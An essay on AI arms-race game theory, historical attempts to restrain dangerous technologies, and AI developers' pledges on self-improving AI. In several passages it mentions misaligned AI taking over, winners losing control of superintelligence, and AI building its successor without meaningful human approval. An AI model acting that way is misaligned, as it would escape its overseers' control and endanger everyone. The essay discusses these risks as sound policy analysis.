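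The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first object that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. They worry about misaligned AI taking over, people misusing AI that obeys them, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that together cause a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. Solving alignment would deal directly with only the first of these dangers. Dealing with the others would also require laws, diplomacy and public debate, which take time however good the AI is.

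Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Tests that show a model is dangerous are of little use if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if each generation of models arrives twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from it before the next one.

These arguments lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. But racing is still each country's best choice whatever the other does, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Showing that a race would be terrible for everyone therefore isn't enough to change what either country should do.

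Being first may not be enough, because a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing the leader's models. Most AI companies are at level 2 or 3 on a security scale where a company at level 5 could withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, or attack its data centres. An intelligence explosion could produce a larger lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

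Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but racing is still weakly dominant, because in the third row a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races too. A government that was at all unsure whether its rival would hold back would still race.

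The benefits of cooperation matter most. Countries that held back together could share safety research, agree on tests and reduce the risk of war, so the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and racing otherwise.

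The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. This could also happen without extra benefits from cooperation. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI might value racing alone at 1 or 2, and would then prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 3.

Even in a stag hunt, holding back is a gamble. With the payoffs in the last row, a country gains 2 by holding back if its rival does the same (5 − 3) and loses 1 if its rival races (1 − 0). If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

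2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3

Now suppose that a rival's victory would be much worse, −5 instead of 0. If the rival races, holding back would then be 6 points worse than racing, and p would have to be above 3/4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the ranking of their numbers means much, so neither threshold is an estimate. But the calculation shows why two people can agree that mutual restraint is best and still disagree about whether to try it, since one may trust the rival less or fear its victory more.

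The danger of extinction also changes the game because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, extinction may be worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff when both race falls to −1 in the first row, each country would rather let the other win than race against it, but would still like to race alone. This is the game of chicken, in which a country can benefit by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what. So fear of extinction might restrain one government and encourage another to look reckless.

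One objection is that if China were certain to race, most of the danger would exist anyway, and the United States might as well try to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that American restraint would make China less likely to do so, especially if the United States also offered cooperation or threatened to sabotage a Chinese project. They don't say what the United States should do if China were certain to race.

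How much American restraint would achieve depends on whether China's leaders see AGI development as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If they see a prisoner's dilemma, they will race whatever the United States does. If they see a stag hunt, an American race gives them a reason to start their own. They don't seem to be racing yet, which is some evidence that they don't see a prisoner's dilemma, though the reason may only be that they don't expect AGI soon or can't get the chips.

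### What would winning take?

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The simplest is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. If China isn't trying to build superintelligence now, an American push to build it could create the competitor Americans fear.

A race could also lead to war. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can't reliably measure its AI capabilities, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win. They might automate more military decisions to save time, possibly including the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. And if one country feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might attack while it still could. The political scientist James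 Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. But if governments wrongly believed it could, that belief would be enough to make them quick to attack in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues don't think a preventive war is inevitable. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research would be extremely risky. The danger would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan also adds to the danger, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

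The last danger is that the winner loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Wang, the founder of Scale AI, also took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". He may see no contradiction, since someone can want his country to win and still fear what it would do in the attempt.

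Aschenbrenner's answer to this danger was to use some of the lead for safety. This works only if China doesn't attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeds, and the United States keeps its models from being stolen. The United States must also know how far ahead it is to judge how much of its lead it can safely use. Its leaders must then choose to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt they would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. After that, the United States would still have to persuade China to accept its safety regime, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make a totalitarian regime permanent, but an American monopoly could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

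Even if the winner spends its whole lead on safety, that may not make up for the time lost by racing. Suppose AGI would take ten years without a race, and a race lets the United States build it in six, a year ahead of China. If the United States then spends that year on safety, AGI arrives after seven years, three years earlier than without the race. The race makes AGI safer only if one year of research on nearly finished systems is worth more than three extra years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner could argue that it is, since researchers would have the actual system to study and powerful AI to help them, but they would also be working when the pressure of the race was greatest.

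A country can make its rival's AI safer without winning the race. No government benefits if another loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States has a reason to share its alignment methods. It did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would be harder if they also made AI more capable or easier to use as a weapon.

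### Does talk of a race help to start one?

In 2013 a friend of Tomasik's suggested that it might be better not to make the idea of an AI arms race too widely known, because governments might take it seriously and start racing earlier, leaving less time for safety research. Tomasik suggested that, if the friend was right, people could promote international cooperation without explaining why.

On balance he thought the risk was modest. Powerful AI was already a familiar idea from films, so silence wouldn't keep governments from thinking of it. Officials can't design inspections for a technology they don't know about. And governments that start thinking about the problem decades ahead have time to negotiate and are less likely to panic than those that discover it late. This last reason was stronger in 2013 than it is now, when many people in the industry expect AGI within a few years.

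In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing. Katja Grace objected to the arms race comparison itself in a 2023 essay for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win by getting ahead, but if the winner might be the AI, hurrying could be the way to lose. Politicians who talk about an arms race may therefore persuade each other that they are in a prisoner's dilemma when they could be in a stag hunt.

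There is a little evidence that race talk affects the debate in China. The United States released its Action Plan a few days before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was there for the conference and heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single remark, but it describes a plausible way for the framing to do harm. Race talk can also make each side think the other's victory would be intolerable, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such hostility leads competitors to take fewer precautions.

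Governments' actions probably matter more than their talk of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead to Chinese retaliation, which leads to more aggressive controls. The analysts worry that a cornered China could look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they are right, politicians who stopped using the word "race" but kept tightening the controls would not reassure China much.

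Wrongly assuming that there is no race is also dangerous. If China started racing while the United States believed the race was a myth, the United States would get the worst payoff in the table. China's plans could change within a few years, and a Chinese company could build AGI even if the government never planned it. People who say that China isn't racing should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

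But the critics aren't asking the United States to ignore China or give up its lead. American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for their own reasons, which gives the country a large head start if a race begins. The government can also protect models from theft and watch for signs of a centralised Chinese project, and neither gives China much reason to race. Export controls are a harder case. They are useful if China is secretly racing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider slowing competitors one of the two main priorities of a racing country, and China may likewise see the controls as a sign that the United States is racing.

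How long the United States could safely wait before joining a race depends mainly on how fast AI can improve itself. If a Chinese project would need years to catch up, the Americans would probably notice it in time to respond. If an intelligence explosion could begin in one secret data centre and finish within months, they might not notice in time. The Chinese government would have the same reason to worry about a secret American data centre.

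## Why are informal agreements not to build self-improving AI fragile?

A government that can't see into its rival's data centres has little reason to trust an understanding that neither side will build self-improving AI. Vinge (1993) thought in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that restraint would fail even without secrecy. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them, by law or by custom, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

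The word "merely" makes this claim stronger than it may seem. Suppose a custom stops the four most careful of five laboratories, and the fifth then needs six more years to finish alone. The least careful laboratory gets the technology, as Vinge feared, but everyone also has six more years to prepare. Whether that is a better outcome depends on what people do with the time. Vinge didn't consider the delay, and the only bans he mentioned came from fiction.

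He also treated laws and customs alike, although a law can come with inspectors and penalties that an informal norm lacks. Since 1939, scientists and governments have tried several times to hold back a dangerous technology with little more than a promise. Most attempts failed, for different reasons, but one worked.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. By 1935 he wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's account based on letters, cables and interviews, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They found scientific secrecy alien, and they thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, which was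 true of the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about this work, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a possibility he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen.

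On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that he told Joliot nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons, but the letter itself was more tentative. He wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

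A proper proposal followed at the end of March, two weeks after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted it would work. Even Fermi had agreed to delay his results because he felt bound by the majority.

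Joliot refused to keep his team's papers private. He disliked secrecy in principle, but most of the team's reasons were about what other people would do. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. If others published first, the French might lose credit and research funding. They thought private papers would probably leak to Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken press report had made it look as if Americans had already published the crucial discovery.

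Joliot's team in France believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. So the pact failed partly because the team overestimated how many laboratories might break it and thought one already had. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official American history, says the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed when Joliot refused. That is fair, but Joliot might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to him to support it.

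Joliot's refusal to withhold his results helped start the competition that Szilard was trying to prevent. In April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It also prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting fission research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

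### The silence that followed

Szilard's plan worked a year later. He withheld a paper of his own, and Columbia persuaded an angry Fermi not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, so they tried to use heavy hydrogen, which is rare, and never had enough of it.

In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journals to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks he had imposed complete censorship without government help. Contributors could expect their papers to be published eventually with the original date, so they could keep quiet without losing credit. A few editors could also enforce the rule on hundreds of scientists. Weart stresses the war's effect. France was falling, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote that six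 months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

Breit's plan also had a narrower aim than the 1939 one. He needed cooperation within only one country, where most physicists now feared the same enemy. He didn't ask anyone to stop research. American physicists kept working on fission, and the secrecy later protected a programme to build the bomb.

Soviet physicists noticed the secrecy. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that papers on atomic topics were missing from scientific journals from the end of 1940. Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, looked for new work on uranium and found none. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that other countries had made the research secret because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to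 leading scientists, officials and Stalin. On 28 September 1942 Stalin approved an order to resume uranium research.

Spies probably did more than the Western silence to give away the secret. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, emphasise intelligence reports, which revealed the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science at the State Defence Committee, recalled Flyorov's letters as an essential factor in the decision, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. Still, a specialist who knew what should have been in the journals could tell without any spies that something was going on. AI researchers could draw similar conclusions if a rival company suddenly stopped publishing on one subject.

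### One scientist who ignored a consensus

Joliot was a leading figure whose agreement the others had tried to get, but a norm can also fail because of someone nobody thought to ask. In December 2015, American, British and Chinese scientific academies held an international summit on whether anyone should edit the genes of human embryos and let them develop into children, who could pass the changes on to later generations. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

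In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Doctors already had safer ways to keep the father's HIV from infecting his children. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment almost unanimously, which shows how strong the consensus against such experiments was. But that consensus hadn't stopped a small team with widely available gene-editing tools and access to fertility treatment.

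The consensus also left some room for interpretation. In a 2017 report, the American national academies had said that trials might be acceptable in future, under strict conditions and for serious diseases. He cited this report to support his work, although most experts thought he came nowhere near meeting its conditions. Several foreign scientists had learned of his plans or of the pregnancy in advance. Some told him they disapproved, but none raised the alarm in public, and the norm didn't specify whom they should alert.

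A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally. The punishment may have deterred others, and no wave of edited babies followed in the next few years, so one violation doesn't necessarily destroy a norm. But the world had time to respond because the immediate harm was limited to a few children. Yudkowsky used the term "unanimous strategies" for plans that a single defector can ruin. An agreement not to build self-improving AI would be such a plan if the first such AI could determine everyone's future, because punishing its builder afterwards wouldn't undo the result.

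### The treaty that nobody could check

He announced his experiment because he wanted recognition for it, but a government that breaks a promise to gain a military advantage has a strong reason to keep it secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was one of Joy's models for giving up dangerous technologies. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no system of inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

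The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop weapons using modern molecular biology. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Foreign governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

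The Biological Weapons Convention is a formal treaty, so an informal norm against self-improving AI would start from a weaker position. Cheating on the convention was easy to hide because it allows defensive research and because a factory can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons in much the same equipment. AI has the same problem, since a data centre can serve customers by day and run automated AI research at night without looking different from the outside.

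A promise that nobody can check also does little to reassure the other side, even when it is kept. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official at Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their old sites in 1991 and found none. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts expected similar trouble with AI agreements in their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*. Experience with climate, fisheries and timber treaties suggested to them that monitoring and enforcement are difficult, if not impossible, because the parties are independent.

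### Where does self-improvement begin?

Inspectors would also need to know what they were looking for. There are many stages between a model that completes a programmer's line of code and one that designs the next model by itself. A developer can pass through all of them without a single dramatic decision. The obvious places to draw a line all have problems:

| Possible rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
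| AI may not write code for building AI | This would ban ordinary programming tools |
| AI may not do most of the research | The answer depends on how one measures the research |
| AI may not design its successor | A person could approve the AI's design without understanding it |
| AI may not improve faster than a certain rate | People can measure the rate only afterwards, and more chips also increase it |

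A rule about AI doing most of the research can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take a person a month, and AI learns to do nine of them in minutes. AI then does 90% of the tasks and projects finish ten times as fast, but the researchers still work full time, now entirely on the tenth task. One manager could honestly report that AI has taken over the research, while another could honestly report that people are as busy as ever and make the important decisions.

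A more principled line would be the point where progress starts to accelerate by itself. But in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, today's AI could be on either side of that point, depending on which published figure for algorithmic progress one uses. An agreement can't work if the parties have to settle an open research question to know whether they are breaking it.

Developers may also break an informal agreement without noticing. Vinge imagined researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been lifeless and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". He similarly observed that most developers of computer networks and of tools that make people more capable don't see their work as a path to superhuman intelligence. If a company increases AI's share of its research by two percentage points a month, it goes from 10% to 90% in 40 months, and no single month looks like a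 violation.

Something like this happened in nuclear physics, where the subject was much better defined. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first and most important step towards making plutonium for a bomb. Weart says they hadn't seen the connection with fission, so they weren't defying Szilard's secrecy plan. Other physicists recognised the danger as soon as they read the paper.

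A vague line causes trouble even if everyone is honest, because each company will tend to see its own tools as harmless and a rival's similar tools as suspicious. A company accused of crossing the line can always answer that people are still in charge. This problem doesn't arise in the formal models, where each action is either safe or unsafe. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of work by Han and others, acknowledges that the research had focused on these two extremes to keep it manageable.

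### A voluntary pause that held

Biologists managed to agree on a pause in 1974. They had recently learned to splice together DNA from different species, making what is called recombinant DNA, and some worried about creating new germs by accident. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off his plan to insert genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That July, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses.

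As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a system of precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

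The pause avoided most of the weaknesses that had undone the other agreements. It lasted about seven months, so a laboratory that cheated would have gained only a short lead. The method was new, and few laboratories could use it. The letter listed particular experiments instead of banning anything that might be dangerous. Most of the laboratories also depended on public money, and NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke its later rules. People could expect to be allowed to do most of the work after the pause, which made it much easier to accept than giving up the work for good.

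The people asking for restraint were also among the leaders in the field, and they were giving up their own experiments. The request to Joliot, by contrast, had come from Szilard and Weisskopf, whom he saw as outsiders, while the most famous physicist at Columbia seemed to be carrying on as normal.

Even so, competition strained the rules. In 1977 it emerged that researchers in San Francisco, who were competing with other teams to clone the insulin gene, had used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. They said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work. NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen, which also limited what anyone could gain by breaking them.

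The pause also could not stop secret military research. While Western biologists were debating how to splice genes safely, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat to apply the same science to weapons. Soviet scientists even attended the Asilomar conference. The agreement restrained academic researchers who published their work and valued each other's good opinion.

The pause is a partial counterexample to Vinge's claim. Gene splicing turned out to be enormously valuable, and a custom against some uses of it did not simply lead someone else to take them up. But a seven-month pause is weak evidence about whether people could give up a valuable technology for decades.

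### How long would a pact survive?

Suppose that n actors can build self-improving AI and that each has a 1% chance of breaking the pact in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody breaks it in ten years is

0.99^(10n)

This is about 61% with five actors and about 0.7% with 50. The table also shows the figures for actors that are each ten times more reliable.

| Capable actors | Ten-year survival at 1% a year | Ten-year survival at 0.1% a year |
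|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 13% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 61% |

If a pact has ten times as many actors, each must be about ten times as reliable for the pact to be equally safe. Cheaper computing tends to increase the number of capable actors, which makes a pact harder to keep. The effect of numbers also helps explain why the recombinant DNA pause was easier to keep. If ten laboratories each had a 1% yearly chance of defecting, a seven-month pause would have about a 94% chance of surviving.

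The 1% is only an illustration, and real actors won't all have the same rate. One reckless actor with a 20% yearly chance of defecting leaves the pact an 11% chance of lasting ten years, even if everyone else never defects. A survey of typical geneticists would have been a poor guide to whether somebody would edit a baby's genes, because He Jiankui, who did it, was not typical.

Independence is the more important assumption, and without it the pact could be either more or less likely to survive. Suppose that 50 actors would all defect in the same crisis, such as a war or a sudden breakthrough, and only then. If the crisis has a 1% chance of occurring each year, each actor still has a 1% yearly risk of defecting, but the pact's chance of surviving ten years rises from 0.7% to 90%. However, if the pact fails, all 50 actors defect at once.

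Our uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If all 50 actors have the same yearly chance of defecting, and that chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the pact has about a 30% chance of lasting ten years. Nearly all of that comes from the 0.1% case. So the 0.7% figure doesn't prove that a large pact is hopeless, although 30% isn't much to rely on either.

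An actor may also defect because it suspects that another already has, and in a larger group it has more actors to suspect. In that case, each actor's rate of defection rises with n, and the formula underestimates the risk of defection. The suspicion doesn't need to be correct. Joliot's team acted on an exaggerated idea of the competition, and the American bomb programme began largely out of fear of a German one that never got very far.

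Seeing a defector fail or go to prison can have the opposite effect, making others less likely to try and lowering the rate of defection over time. But people can learn from the first defection only if they survive it, so this deterrent is more useful against a company that automates a little too much of its research than against one that starts an intelligence explosion.

### Promises with penalties

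*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studied whether developers could restrain themselves if promising to do so were voluntary. It extended their earlier race model, in which players cut corners and end up worse off as a group if the risk of a setback is neither very low nor very high.

In the new version, players can promise before the race to work safely in every round. The promise takes effect only if both players make it. A player who refuses can work unsafely without penalty, but if a player promises and then cheats, the other player or an outside institution, such as the European Union, can slow the cheat down. The other player also slows down if they punish the cheat themselves, but not if an institution does it.

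The population contains several kinds of player. Some always work safely but never promise anything, and some take risks and openly refuse to promise safety. Cheats promise to be safe and then break their word. Some players keep their promises but leave punishment to others. Enforcers work safely with anyone who promises to do the same, punish those who cheat, and work unsafely against anyone who refuses to promise. Players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

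At low risk, the open risk-takers dominate. At intermediate risk the enforcers do, and at high risk most players act safely without an agreement. Han and colleagues consider each of these the best outcome for its level of risk. Punishing all unsafe work would also suppress it at low risk, where it makes the players better off on average. As in the earlier model, judging outcomes by how well the players do ignores people outside the race.

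The model supports penalties more than promises. In the main example, punishment slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer only from 1 to 0.7, the enforcer can still finish first. If it slows the enforcer from 1 to 0, cheats persist in the population. So a pledge does little by itself when enforcing it would slow the honest players too much.

Han and colleagues suggested penalties AI developers could use against each other. Developers could stop sharing knowledge with a team that cuts corners, or damage its reputation so that it struggles to hire people. An institution could deny the team access to a common pool of AI research. The list also includes cyberattacks, but a company could hardly carry these out legally, and they might start a worse conflict than the one they were meant to settle.

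Enforcers also remove the advantage of refusing to sign by working unsafely against anyone who refuses. This makes sense if the danger is a setback for one company, but it is an alarming way to enforce an agreement on self-improving AI, because a second developer becomes reckless in response to the first.

The model is also more favourable to agreements than reality is in some important ways. Enforcers can tell when the other player has been unsafe, whereas the Soviet weapons programme stayed hidden for years. The main analysis has only two players in each race, although Han and colleagues expect similar results with more. They also describe the agreements as binding and suggest legal contracts to enforce them, so their result supports contracts with penalties rather than informal agreements.

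### Why a decisive prize undermines cooperation

People who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep an agreement without courts, because anyone who cheats loses the later benefits of cooperation. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used for the case for racing, each country gets 3 a round if neither races, 2 if both do, and 4 if it races alone. If each country holds back until the other races, and then races forever, a country that cheats gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). A country gains nothing overall by cheating if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

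With a 90% chance of another round, holding back is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 22, so cooperation looks fairly secure. But this assumes the other country notices the cheating at once. If a country can race secretly for seven rounds, cheating is worth slightly more than holding back. If a round lasts a year, that means seven years of secrecy, and the Soviet government hid its biological weapons for much longer.

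An agreement is harder to sustain when cheating could win a decisive prize, because the winner no longer has to worry about later rounds. Suppose a country that cheats has some chance of immediately winning a lasting advantage worth 100, and otherwise the race continues as before. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 10%. If the prize is worth 1,000, a chance of 1% is enough. Two countries that keep hundreds of trade agreements with each other might therefore still break an agreement not to build self-improving AI.

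The 2021 model has the same feature. In its main example, two safe players each earn 100 from selling their products along the way and 5,000 from their half of the final prize, so only about 2% of their income depends on continuing to deal with each other. The penalties still work because they slow the cheat down, which makes it less likely to win. But they have to take effect before the race ends, which would be difficult if the last stage of self-improvement took only a few weeks.

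All this assumes that developers expect to benefit from winning the race. A developer that expected to lose control of its AI would have no reason to cheat, and might hold back without any agreement. The developers most likely to defect are those who believe that the first self-improving AI will decide the future and that they could make it safe. They may be as worried about unsafe AI as anyone else in the pact, but if they begin to doubt that the others will comply, that worry gives them a reason to break the pact and try to build a safe AI first.

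## What have AI developers promised about self-improvement, and what have they done?

The leading AI developers have not yet agreed to leave self-improving AI unbuilt, a pact that any of them might break if it doubted that its rivals would keep it. Their main pledges since 2017 commit them only to take precautions when AI helps to build better AI. A group of scientists came closer to a prohibition in 2024, but they had no power to impose it on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and OpenAI has set a date by which it wants to automate a researcher.

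### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) after a conference at Asilomar, where biologists had replaced their pause on gene splicing with precautions in 1975. Two of the 23 principles bear on the race argument. Under "Race Avoidance", the institute wrote that "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Under the other, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could make them rapidly better or more numerous "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

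The second of these assumes that somebody may build self-improving AI and calls only for care. It doesn't specify the measures or who would decide whether they were strict enough. In 1974 the biologists had listed particular experiments and asked everyone to postpone them, so a colleague could tell whether a laboratory was complying, which nobody could do with the 2017 wording. That wording also leaves out systems that improve slowly, so a company that expects slow progress could consider itself exempt.

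About 5,700 people have signed the Asilomar AI Principles. According to the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution that recites the principles in full, 1,797 of the signers were AI and robotics researchers. Some of the others were wealthy and powerful. But they all signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

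The computer scientist Dan Weld raised a further difficulty about a separate principle, against an arms race in autonomous weapons, saying that it "doesn't seem to have any operational form" (Conn, 2017, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*). Because a race involves at least two sides, each can blame the other and promise to relax as soon as its rival does. The same problem applies to corner-cutting by AI companies, since a company that shortens its safety tests can always say that its competitors did so first.

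### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed their joint statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes five red lines. The one on self-improvement rules out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It covers new systems at least as capable as the original, not only exact copies, so it would also apply to an AI that trained its own successor.

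This wording is much stricter than Asilomar's in one respect, because it covers what an AI is able to do. A developer would have to show that its AI couldn't build a successor alone, not just that it hadn't done so. But the exception for approval and assistance is broad. An AI could do nearly all the work of designing the next model and still comply if a person helped a little and approved the result.

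The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Their response has some value because Americans often assume that China would never discuss such limits. But it didn't commit the officials to a policy, and the signatories could not bind the companies that build frontier models.

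### What the companies promised in Seoul

Companies made their own promises two months later, at a summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK government says more organisations had joined by February 2025.

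Each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions could keep its risks below those thresholds.

This clause is the closest thing to a promise of abstention that the companies have signed together. The text doesn't mention self-improvement, so the clause would restrain self-improving AI only if a company's thresholds covered it. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their governments "as appropriate". A company that considers automated AI research an acceptable risk can therefore pursue it without breaking the commitment. The signatories may also change their approach later if they publicly explain the change.

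The promise to publish frameworks is the easiest of these to check, and its deadline was a summit in France in early 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, at least four of the original 16 signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline. The count does not cover whether the 12 companies have followed their frameworks, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

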